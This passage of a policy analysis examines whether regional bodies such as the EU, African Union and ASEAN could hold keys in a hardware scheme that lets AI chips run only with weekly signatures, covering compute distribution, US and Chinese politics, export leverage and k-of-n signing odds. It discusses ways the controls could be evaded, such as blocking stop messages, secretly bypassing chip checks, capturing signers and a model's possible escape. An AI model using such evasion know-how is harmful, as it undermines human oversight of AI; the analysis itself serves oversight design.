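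| ASEAN | Yes | Treaties bind members; no direct power over firms | Guides, roadmap and voluntary safety network | About 100 professionals for all subjects | About $20 million for the secretariat, in equal shares | None in votes or dues; Indonesia is the largest |
| Mercosur | Yes | Binds members, often only after national laws | No major programme | Small secretariat | Small; paid by members | Brazil |
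| COMESA | Yes | Binds members; can fine firms over competition | No major programme | Competition lawyers and economists | Members' dues; merger fees help pay for the competition authority | None |
| Andean Community | Yes | Direct, with a court | No binding AI law | Trade officials and lawyers | Small; paid by members | None; Colombia has the largest economy |
| Eurasian Economic Union | Yes | Direct, including product rules and some fines | A priority of the 2026 chair | About 1,000, mostly in trade and customs | About 85% from Russia | Russia |
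| Gulf Cooperation Council | Yes, within its members | Mostly through national governments | No common AI law | Officials and standards engineers | Equal shares | Saudi Arabia |
| Council of Europe | Yes | Treaties and court judgments bind states | AI convention | Mostly lawyers and administrators | More than €600 million | None |

All eight bodies have legal personality, which the AI Office lacks. ASEAN, for instance, has it under Article 3 of its Charter. Legal personality therefore does little to distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

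The larger difference is between bodies with AI plans and bodies with supranational power. Governments can easily endorse an AI strategy that offers them advice and training and leaves decisions to them. They have given regional bodies binding powers mainly over trade, because each country wants to be sure its neighbours follow the same rules. Those powers cover narrow subjects such as mergers, trademarks and customs, and governments have not yet had a similar reason to hand over power over AI.

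Trade could give a region's governments a reason to create a common authority. If they all required the signature check in imported chips, manufacturers could deal with that authority instead of with each country separately. Africa has a possible model in a competition protocol that the AU adopted in 2023, which provides for an authority covering the whole continental free trade area once enough states have ratified it. An AI chip authority built the same way would have the AU's membership and powers similar to COMESA's, but it would take years to negotiate.

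### Should a weak body start anyway?

If these bodies had to become strong before signing, they could be excluded for good. The first signers would choose the hardware, the signature format and the reasons for refusing to sign, and any region that joined later would have to accept those choices. Few organizations build expertise before they have a job that needs it. The AI Office, for example, expanded its enforcement staff because it had a law to enforce.

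Gomes's pilots would be a cheap way to start. An authority could count the governed chips in a few hospitals, check that the protected processors worked and keep public records of what it found. Any harm from a mistake would be local. The authority could also practise signing by publishing a signature every week for a year, using a test key that no real chip accepted. This would show whether its staff could keep to the schedule through holidays, power cuts and changes of leadership, without putting the world's data centres at risk.

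A weak signer would be easy to capture. A company with $3 billion worth of chips could match the ASEAN secretariat's yearly budget with less than 1% of that sum. Without bribing anybody, it could fund the signer's laboratory, lend it engineers or offer its best staff better jobs. Governments have other methods, such as spying. In 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that computers in the AU's headquarters, which China had built and paid for, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. Chinese and AU officials denied it, but an organization that cannot afford its own secure building would have trouble convincing others that its key was safe.

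Gomes recognizes the risk of capture and proposes several safeguards besides joint approval. Every action would go into a record that nobody can secretly alter, civil society groups would have seats in the oversight bodies, and the rules would expire unless their makers renewed them. These safeguards would work well against an authority that gave licences to its friends, because the record would show who got them. They would work less well against a captured signer, because its weekly signatures would look the same as an honest signer's until a week when it should have refused to sign.

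Unannounced drills would help with that. During a candidate's year with the test key, the organizers could show it realistic evidence of a dangerous model and see whether it refused to sign. A body that signed anyway, or asked its largest donor first, would not be ready for a real key. It could keep inspecting chips while it improved, since other inspectors can repeat a doubtful inspection.

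## Whom would regional signers leave out, and would the countries with the chips accept them?

If the EU, the African Union and ASEAN held the three keys in Buterin's scheme, they would represent about a third of the world's people, and their member countries would host well under a fifth of its AI computing power. The United States and China have most of the chips and belong to no regional body with powers over AI, so foreign officials would decide each week whether American and Chinese data centres could run.

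### Where the chips are

In 2024 Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted 39 countries with public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres where customers can rent computing power. Thirty of those countries had regions that offered GPUs, the main type of AI chip. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52, according to Gomes.

This count makes the world look more equal than it was, because a region with a few thousand chips counts as much as one with 100,000. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world total.

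Newer estimates use different methods but show a similar imbalance. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (*Geopolitics of AI*). A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the EU below 5%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, assumes roughly 5% for all of Europe, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. That 5% includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's own share is probably somewhat lower.

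China's share is the hardest to estimate. Europe 2031 puts it at around 11% by electrical power but only about 5% by the work the chips can do, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds, since they cover only verified systems. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Any smuggled chips that contained the signature check would stop working along with all the others.

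Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American but also run data centres in Europe, so part of Europe's small share of that computing power belongs to them.

The distribution of computing power outside the United States and China may also change. Europe 2031 projects that Europe's share will rise to 8% in 2028 and fall back to slightly above 5% by 2031, when countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11%. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil have together announced sites that would use almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 projected for Europe. Many of these sites may never open, but signers chosen today for their region's computing power could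 be hard to justify on that basis five years later.

### Where the people are

The distribution of people is almost the reverse. The population shares below are approximate, and the computing shares come from the estimates above.

| | Share of the world's people | Share of AI computing power | Regional body that could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | About 72% | None |
| China | 17% | 5–15%, depending on the measure | None |
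| EU | 5% | Under 5% | European Commission or a new agency |
| Africa | 19% | Small | African Union, with little power over firms |
| ASEAN members | 8% | Small, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore | ASEAN, with a voluntary AI safety network |
| South Asia | 24% | Small | None that works well |

The United States belongs to the Organization of American States and to APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. China belongs to APEC and to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that also includes Russia and India. None of these organizations can regulate an AI company or a chip, so to take part in the signing, each country would need a national key or a share in a new institution.

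South Asia has a regional organization, SAARC, but its leaders have not held a summit since 2014. India and several other members pulled out of the next one, in Pakistan, after an attack on an Indian army base in 2016. China, Japan and South Korea share only a small secretariat in Seoul that promotes cooperation. A system of regional signers would therefore leave out South and East Asia, which have about 44% of the world's people, unless India, China and their neighbours set up new regional bodies or signed as individual states.

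### Who would be hurt

An AI catastrophe that threatened human survival would put a person in Nigeria in as much danger as a person in Germany. If signers should represent the people at risk, the keys would have to be allocated by population, and Europe would have a weak claim to one.

Smaller disasters would probably do more damage where governments have fewer security experts and weaker hospitals. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the United Nations held a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026 because the risks were growing faster than many countries' ability to deal with them. It also reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Most governments evidently see AI as their concern, whether or not they have any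 chips.

A halt would also affect people without local chips. By the 2024 count, roughly 150 countries had no public cloud region. A clinic in one of them may send its scans to an AI service in Ireland or Virginia, which would stop working if a signer refused to authorize the chips. The clinic's government would have no signing key and might have no contact with the official who refused.

Some users in poorer countries would have a little protection. Gomes notes that smaller open-weight models can run on conventional servers, so they would mostly keep working during a soft pause. These models are less capable than the services people would lose, but a health ministry could keep one ready for a pause.

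### Would a European key be unfair?

Opponents of a European key would say that one rich region was again making rules for people who can't vote in its elections. They could point to the EU's 2023 law against deforestation, which bans the sale of palm oil, cocoa, coffee and other goods from recently cleared land. Seventeen developing countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, protested that year that the law was discriminatory and ignored local conditions. By the end of 2025 the EU had postponed it twice. The protests may have contributed, but those countries had two years to lobby and exports that Europe wanted. If the EU refused to sign a chip authorization, they would have only days to lobby, and many would have little to bargain with.

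The comparison is limited because a weekly signature leaves much less room for detailed rules than a trade law does. The EU could not use its signature to tell a Kenyan hospital which model to buy or how to handle patients' data, and refusing to sign would stop Europe's chips too.

European priorities would still influence the reasons for refusing authorization. Gomes argues that the AI Act's computation threshold suits the largest models and gives regulators less control over small ones that people adapt locally, although removing their safeguards can take only minutes. In a country that relies on small models, fraud or hacking with altered ones may be a more pressing danger than a frontier model's escape. A European signer might never refuse authorization because of such misuse. But stopping industrial chips would do little to prevent misuse of models that run on ordinary computers, so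 an African or Asian signer could not solve this problem by refusing to sign either.

Defenders of a European key can reply that a region with few chips is a more neutral judge because it has less reason than the United States to be lenient with its own laboratories. This neutrality would be a considerable advantage under a system of chip licences. It matters less with device-independent signatures, because no signer can exempt its own chips.

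A region with few chips would also lose less from a pause, though its losses would extend beyond its own chips. The EU would directly lose under 5% of the world's AI computing power, but European banks, hospitals and factories also use services that run on American chips. The US government would still suspect the EU of a commercial motive. The African Union has even less computing power and no frontier laboratories to protect, so it would be a more neutral signer than the EU on this point, although its reliance on donors would leave it more exposed to pressure.

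Another defence is that a European key would be better than leaving the decision to the United States and China, which have already begun talking without anyone else. After their leaders met in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If this grew into joint control of the world's chips, everyone else would depend on two governments that might both prefer to keep a dangerous race going. The holder of a third key could refuse to sign even if both wanted to continue.

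Countries could disagree about whether the EU counts as a third side alongside the United States and China. Twenty-three of its 27 members belong to NATO, the military alliance led by the United States, so Beijing might see an American key and a European key as two Western keys. India's only gain from the arrangement would be a somewhat lower chance that Washington and Beijing would decide everything together. That gain is a better argument for having several independent signers than for choosing the EU in particular.

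A chip law could involve the people the EU leaves out by giving the African Union and ASEAN the right to send observers, see the evidence, and publicly ask for a refusal or a restart. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of GPUs, funded by governments, businesses and philanthropies, to give countries a basic level of computing power. If those pools used governed chips, regional inspectors would have chips in their own region to inspect. Neither measure would give these countries a vote on the weekly signature.

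### What the United States and China want

The current US government opposes the kind of institution that a signing scheme would need. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US government was rejecting any push to regulate AI, while Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight at the United Nations. A year earlier, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A foreign signer whose key could switch off data centres in Texas would have that kind of control.

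A later president might be more willing but would still need a two-thirds majority in the Senate to approve a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected a global ban on nuclear tests, even though the US had already stopped testing. Two years earlier it had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into American chemical plants. But the US law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A similar clause in a chip treaty would defeat a device-independent signature, since the president could use it to keep American chips running.

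China officially favours global rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, supports a role for the United Nations and opposes exclusive blocs. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. China would probably find a UN signer easier to accept than a European one. A signer that treated all chips alike would also suit China, which complains that export controls discriminate against it.

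However, China has shown little tolerance for chips that others might control. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches, and argued publicly that they never should. Given this reaction to a suspected risk, Beijing would be unlikely to accept a real shutdown mechanism unless it had helped design the hardware and held a key itself.

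Fear of each other could still bring the two countries to an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state close to dominance through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, as would a state that lost control of its AI. They expect rivals to respond with sabotage, from cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres. A shared pause button looks far less damaging than a missile strike, and it would let each government see the other's chips stop at the same time as its own.

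This reasoning explains why the United States and China might want a pause, but not why they would invite the EU to sign. They might prefer to hold the only two signing keys, perhaps with a neutral technical office to check the hardware. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that analysts saw a shared danger but also continuing competition. A third signer might become useful if neither country trusted the other's account of an incident, since each would want someone else to examine the evidence.

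Holding a key would also reassure a great power less than a veto on the UN Security Council does. A permanent member can veto any action against itself, but a signer can't keep its own chips running if another signer refuses to authorize them. The United States would therefore be giving up a protection it has always kept at the United Nations.

The scheme would barely work without the United States. Even if every chip outside the country carried the check, a pause could cut at most 28% of the world's computing power. In practice it would cut far less, because American companies design most of the chips that other countries use.

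China matters less to the world's total AI computing power, at least for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A pause could therefore cut the world's total by 90% even if every Huawei chip kept running. Such a pause would be very hard politically, because Congress would be asked to shut down American laboratories while Chinese ones kept working.

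### Who is asking for global rules?

Most of the governments that have called for international control of AI have few AI chips. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), led by Finland and Norway, had 22 signatories when it appeared on 21 September. They were leaders from 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The presidents and prime ministers who signed mostly govern small or medium-sized countries. The 20 countries have about 500 million people, or 6% of the world's population. Nobody signed for the United States, China, India or Japan.

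Only eight EU governments were on the list, and France, which has Europe's largest plans for AI data centres, was not one of them. Others could still join the call, so absence did not necessarily mean opposition. Von der Leyen had called for the "pacing" of frontier models five days earlier, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Her signature did not commit the absent governments or the European Parliament.

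The call also involves much less than a signing scheme would. It proposes that UN members explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but the model would keep running unless the states agreed to act. Regional organizations would help coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, which is close to what the AI Office already does.

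Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the Bridgetown summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. At the summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a global framework within a year and to set up independent oversight. That deadline would be ambitious even for a voluntary framework. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate in detail, even though the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it.

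Canada has proposed a separate body, the Technology Stability Board. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used to chair. That board coordinates the rules for banks, but its recommendations bind no country. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed setting up an AI safety organization with other G7 governments on 22 September (Karadeglija's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). Ten weeks later he was still telling reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026)). Three European policy organizations backed the Technology Stability Board in their November letter to EU leaders, but support from outside the G7 can't replace the consent of the United States, which is a member.

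The EU hopes American politics will help. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Uuk. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress but said it would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

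The new Congress can hold hearings, fund research into chip security and pass laws the president is willing to sign. It can't negotiate a treaty, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The United States also chairs the G20 in 2026 and the G7 in 2027, so its government, which rejects global regulation, will have a large say over two of the three agendas Virkkunen named. The elections do show that concern about AI can win votes, which may matter more for the next president than for this one.

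### Could Europe make them accept?

The EU has one kind of leverage in its control over who can sell to about 450 million people. Companies often follow EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making several, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights*, an opinion piece in EUalive, argues that enforcing the AI Act can give Europe influence even though Europe produces almost none of the world's frontier models. Some members of the European Parliament are less hopeful and note that most leading developers are based elsewhere, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

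The sceptics have the better case on chips. An import rule would cover less than 5% of the world's AI computing power, and Nvidia has already made a separate chip for one market, the H20 for China, because American rules barred it from selling its best chips there. It could do the same for Europe by turning on the signature check only in chips sold there, which would leave the EU able to pause only those chips.

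The EU could set a tougher condition by refusing to let a company sell any general-purpose model in Europe that it had trained or run on chips without the check. This would affect data centres in Texas, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all want European customers. The companies would weigh the income they could lose against the risk of a foreign shutdown, and some might leave the European market. The US government, which responded to a fine on X with threats and visa bans, could also forbid them to comply. Market access might persuade companies to accept inspections or better reporting, but it would probably not make a superpower accept a shutdown mechanism.

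Europe's stronger leverage comes from ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan, which uses these machines, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) points out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled nuclear goods.

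Belfield would use this concentration to create an incentive. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only states whose AI rules an international agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The incentive would be strong for countries that have to buy chips abroad, such as Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but weak for the United States, whose companies design them. Europe would have to apply pressure further up the supply chain, for example by refusing new EUV machines to any factory that made AI chips without the signature check.

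The timing partly favours Europe. Europe 2031 projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031. At least 340 ÷ 370, or 92%, of the 2031 capacity would therefore be built after the start of 2026. If every new chip had carried the check from that date, a 90% pause would have been possible in 2031 without altering any older chips. Each year of delay makes this harder. If the world had already installed 150 gigawatts without the check, a pause in 2031 could cut at most 220 ÷ 370, or 59%, of capacity.

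But a refusal to export would take effect slowly, because chip makers already have hundreds of EUV machines that would keep making chips after new deliveries stopped. Withholding spare parts and repairs would hurt sooner. It would also hit Taiwan first, even though Europe would be trying to change a decision made by the US government.

ASML's machines also rely on American parts. Their light source comes from Cymer, a subsidiary in San Diego, and the United States claims the right to restrict foreign products that contain American technology. In 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew a licence for the first EUV machine bound for China, and it has not allowed one to go there since. If Europe threatened to withhold machines, the United States could threaten to withhold the parts needed to build them.

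Brussels can't use this leverage alone, because the Netherlands issues ASML's export licences. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, but supporting an international institution is a much smaller step than putting the country's most valuable company at risk. In 2024 the government promised €2.5 billion for the region around ASML's headquarters after the company hinted that it might expand elsewhere.

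The Dutch have also seen how quickly a chip dispute can turn against them. In September 2025 the government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories, and European carmakers began running short of simple chips. The government suspended its order after seven weeks. A dispute over EUV machines would involve much more valuable chips, and it might be with the United States, which guarantees Dutch security.

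ASML's machines would work better as a reward for China than as a threat, since China already can't get the EUV models. Europe could offer them if China built the check into its own chips and let inspectors confirm it. The United States would almost certainly object, because China could keep the machines and later make chips without the check. The offer may also lose its value if China develops its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, although it had not yet produced a working chip.

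The United States is meanwhile trying to turn Pax Silica, the alliance it leads on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact that includes Europe. EU countries objected that the text was vague and could limit their freedom to regulate, and they also disagreed over its reference to superintelligence (Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026)). If they joined and promised to coordinate their export controls, the Netherlands might have to consult Washington before using ASML's licences to pressure the United States.

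## How much power would one regional signer have under different signing rules?

Under the three-of-three rule in *d/acc*, the chips keep running only if all three signers authorize them. A regional body with one of the keys could therefore halt the world's governed AI chips as easily as the United States or China could, but it could not keep them running if another signer refused. Belfield likens this kind of shared control to distributing a veto.

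*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that such a veto makes it harder for one actor to take a dangerous step alone, but also gives enormous power to everyone who can block the others. The paper compares this shared control to the locks on nuclear weapons, which open only when several authorized people cooperate. Those weapons stay locked nearly all the time, but AI chips are supposed to run almost constantly, so a missing approval would do far more damage.

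Under a looser k-of-n rule, no single signer can stop the chips. Stopping them takes two refusals under two-of-three and three under five-of-seven. Seven keys would leave room for several regional bodies, such as the EU, the African Union and ASEAN, alongside the United States and China. Under five-of-seven, those three regional bodies could together stop the chips against the wishes of both superpowers.

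### Accidents and emergencies

No signer has a track record, so all the probabilities here are invented for illustration. Suppose each signer accidentally misses 0.1% of weeks, or about one week in 19 years, and that the signers fail independently. Under three-of-three, the chips run all year only if all three signers sign 52 times each. The chance of that is 0.999<sup>156</sup>, or about 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of an accidental halt. Under two-of-three, the chips halt only if at least two signers miss the same week. The chance of that is about 3 × 0.001<sup>2</sup> a week, or 0.016% a year.

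Now suppose each signer has a 70% chance of rightly refusing in a crisis. A three-of-three rule fails to halt the chips only if all three sign, which happens in 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7%, of crises, so it halts them in 97.3%. A two-of-three rule halts them only if at least two signers refuse, which happens in 0.7<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> × 0.3, or 78.4%, of crises. The last row of the table adds false alarms, assuming each signer misreads the evidence and refuses in 1% of ordinary weeks.

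| | Three-of-three | Two-of-three | Five-of-seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that stop the chips | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Accidental halt in a given year | 14% | 0.016% | 0.0002% |
| Halt in a crisis | 97.3% | 78.4% | 97.1% |
| Halts caused by false alarms | About 1.5 a year | One in 65 years | One in 570 years |

Moving from three-of-three to two-of-three almost eliminates accidental halts, but the signers then miss about one crisis in five. Five-of-seven seems to avoid this trade-off because three of the seven signers will probably notice a crisis but will very rarely make the same mistake in the same week.

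But that assumes all seven bodies are good at recognizing danger, and few regional bodies have anyone who tests frontier models. If three of the seven signers had a 70% chance of refusing in a crisis and the other four only 30%, the chips would stop in about 75% of crises, slightly less often than under a two-of-three rule with competent signers.

### When one signature decides the outcome

Moving from three-of-three to two-of-three signing gives a regional signer less power in ordinary weeks but more in a crisis. In an ordinary week the other two almost always sign, so the regional signer's refusal would nearly always stop the chips under three-of-three and hardly ever under two-of-three. In a crisis, its decision changes the outcome under three-of-three only if both of the others sign, which happens 9% of the time. Under two-of-three, it changes the outcome whenever the others disagree,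 which happens 42% of the time. A body that can sign on time but judges risk poorly is therefore a greater liability in a crisis under two-of-three than under three-of-three.

A lone refusal under a three-of-three rule would usually be a mistake. Suppose again that one week in 520 is dangerous. Exactly one signer refuses in 18.9% of dangerous weeks and 2.9% of ordinary ones, but ordinary weeks are 519 times as common, so only about 1.2% of lone refusals would come in a dangerous week. When exactly two of the three signers refuse, the week would be dangerous 74% of the time.

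*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one of several well-meaning agents can start something alone, it gets started more often than it should. Armstrong (2016) adds that if any one of many agents can block a project, each should raise its estimate of the project's benefits. By this reasoning, a chip signer that is the only one wanting to refuse should look for stronger evidence and ask why the others are willing to sign.

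*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues, more hopefully, that rational agents already take the decision rule into account. But signers could overdo this, each leaving the unpopular refusal to someone else. If that lowered each signer's chance of refusing in a crisis from 70% to 40%, a three-of-three rule would halt the chips in 78.4% of crises, the same share as a two-of-three rule with signers who each refuse 70% of the time.

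A veto holder could also use its key for blackmail. Aarne and Petrie discuss this danger for chips whose rules expire unless every approver signs an update. An approver could refuse to sign until it got concessions. The threat would be worst if that approver had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because its refusal would then disable only everyone else's.

They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a decision by themselves, and suggest that smaller states could share a vote as a bloc. For a regional body, a shared vote might carry very little power. If the United States and China each had three of the seven votes in a five-of-seven system, either could stop the chips by withholding its signatures. The seventh vote would never change the result, because the two countries together would have six votes, while either one plus the seventh would have only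 four.

### When signers fail together

Independence is the weakest assumption in these calculations. Signers who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives shared evidence, methods and circumstances as reasons why even secret votes tend to be right or wrong together. Dietrich's *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* uses the example of economic advisers in 2007, who had learned similar theories and were looking at the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

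Adding members doesn't solve this. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that as a jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Chip signers would be in a similar position if they all read the same laboratory's safety report.

Suppose that in one crisis out of five, a misleading report persuades every signer to sign. In the other four, each signer has an 87.5% chance of refusing, so each signer's overall chance of refusing is still 70%. Three-of-three and five-of-seven rules would both halt the chips in about 80% of crises instead of 97%, and adding more signers who read the same report would not raise that figure.

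A single accident can also stop several signers at once. If a faulty update to common signing software blocked every signature in one week out of 520, the chance of a halt would be roughly 10% a year under two-of-three or five-of-seven. Political pressure could have the same effect, for example if Washington threatened the EU with tariffs and the African Union with aid cuts in the same week. All 27 EU states also belong to the Council of Europe, so giving each organization a key would let the same governments influence both.

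Ethereum developers face a smaller version of this problem with rollups, separate networks that process transactions and settle them on the main blockchain. Some rollups have a security council that can override the software in an emergency. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) calculates how often such councils would fail if each member had a 10% chance of "breaking". He warns that the members are not really independent, since someone could coerce or hack them all in the same way. Where six of eight members must agree, at least three have to come from outside the main organization, which is enough to block the rest.

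A five-of-seven chip scheme could go further and limit any alliance to two keys, so that no alliance could stop the chips or keep them running on its own. The signers should also rely on different kinds of evidence. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Buterin argues that two very different systems for checking transactions are much less likely to have bugs at the same time than two of the same type. Similarly, one chip signer might rely on model tests, another on data centre inspections and a third on reports of cyberattacks.

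### Signing only for chips in the region

Each region could instead sign only for the chips in its territory. This fits the way regulators already work, and the EU would find it easier to justify than power over data centres in Texas. A wrongful refusal would also stop only the chips in that region.

The hardware would need a way to determine its location. Aarne and Petrie describe region locks, which shut a chip down unless it can show that it is close enough to an approved server. A regional body could run the servers on its territory and switch them off to start a pause. In the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), circuits on each chip send out unique numbers and require a matching authorization, so a regional signer would need to know which chips were in its territory. That could be difficult, because Epoch AI could trace only about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips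 to a particular company, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

Territorial signing removes the all-or-nothing property of Buterin's scheme. The EU could pause only its own small share of the world's AI computing power. Even if the United States and China both stopped all their chips, global AI computing power would fall by about 82%, short of Buterin's 90%. Any government could also keep its own data centres running while others paused, and so exempt its armed forces, which Buterin wanted to prevent.

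Companies would have a reason to build new data centres in whichever region seemed least likely to refuse authorization. They could move existing work much sooner, because a customer in Frankfurt can rent chips in Virginia. *The Closing Window* (2026) also warns that advances in distributed training could let someone train a catastrophically dangerous model across clusters that are each small enough to be legal. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect that many data centres will eventually be able to work as one. If so, a laboratory that lost its European chips could spread the work over smaller sites elsewhere.

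Some regions would have no signer. If chips in India could run without a signature, work that other regions had stopped would move there, but if they needed one, they could not run. Regions with few chips would also lose influence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the concern that countries in the "Compute Desert" have few prospects of influencing AI by controlling computing power. With a device-independent signature, the African Union's key would at least affect chips everywhere, whereas a territorial key would cover only the small share of chips in Africa.

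### Grace periods, substitutes and time limits

A grace period of, say, two weeks after a signature was due would prevent many accidental halts but delay every deliberate pause. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggests storing several licences on a chip as a similar protection against unnecessary interruptions.

Signers could publish a stop message that cancelled the grace period, but an owner who wanted to keep running the chips could block it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* relies on expiring permissions because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded chips with no internet connection. A stop message would therefore make only honest owners stop at once, and anyone who blocked it would still get the two extra weeks.

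Chips could also slow down instead of stopping, an option that O'Gara and colleagues mention for expired licences. A drop to 10% of normal speed would still meet the lower end of Buterin's target and might keep a hospital's most urgent services running. It would reduce the harm from a mistaken refusal, but dangerous work could also continue slowly.

A substitute signer would hold a spare key in case the main signer failed. If each of the three signers had a substitute that was equally reliable and failed independently, the annual chance of an accidental halt would fall from 14% to about 0.016%. A substitute for a body like AFRINIC should be under a different country's courts, or one lawsuit could disable both.

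However, the chips can't distinguish a refusal from a breakdown, so a substitute could override a refusal. If each substitute judged the evidence for itself, with the same 70% chance of refusing, a three-of-three rule would halt the chips in 87% of crises instead of 97.3%. A treaty could forbid substitutes to sign once the main signer had announced a refusal. Spare keys would also give thieves more targets and make it easier to sign in secret. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping keys in hardware that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody can approve two conflicting instructions.

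Time limits can shorten a single signer's veto. Buterin would let any one council member delay withdrawals from a rollup for one or two weeks, so that the others have time to act. *Stage 1 requirements update*, a post on an Ethereum forum, describes emergency pauses that expire automatically. AI chips could similarly accept two signatures once two weeks had passed without all three. One signer could then stop the world's governed chips for two weeks, but would have to persuade another signer to extend the halt. With the earlier figures, 97.3% of crises would lead to at least a short halt, but only 78.4% to one longer than two weeks.

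This would limit both blackmail and the harm from a false alarm. But it would also end a justified pause if the refusing signer could not convince any others, and a developer might just wait for the two weeks to pass. The rule would need a waiting period between refusals, because otherwise a signer could sign once and immediately begin another two-week refusal.

### A signer that only checks the procedure

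In its narrowest role, a regional body would only check that others had followed the agreed procedure. Two other signers would judge the risk. If both decided to sign, the regional body would confirm that independent evaluators had delivered their reports, that the decision-makers had declared their conflicts of interest, and that the reasons for the decision were recorded. It would then have to sign, even if its staff thought the decision was wrong.

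The Commission's Joint Research Centre already does something similar for lorries when it certifies national authorities without judging whether any driver is too tired to drive. Gomes's proposed regional authorities would also check compliance, but they would check whether chips comply rather than whether other signers' decisions do.

A regional body could do this with a small team of lawyers and record-keepers, and it would need far fewer specialists than the AI Office would need to judge danger itself. The task would fit EU limits on delegation better than an open-ended judgment about catastrophe, and a court could review it more quickly. The body would also see fewer secrets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that veto holders need details of a training run, some of which may be commercially sensitive. A procedural signer would mostly need proof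 that the right people had seen those details.

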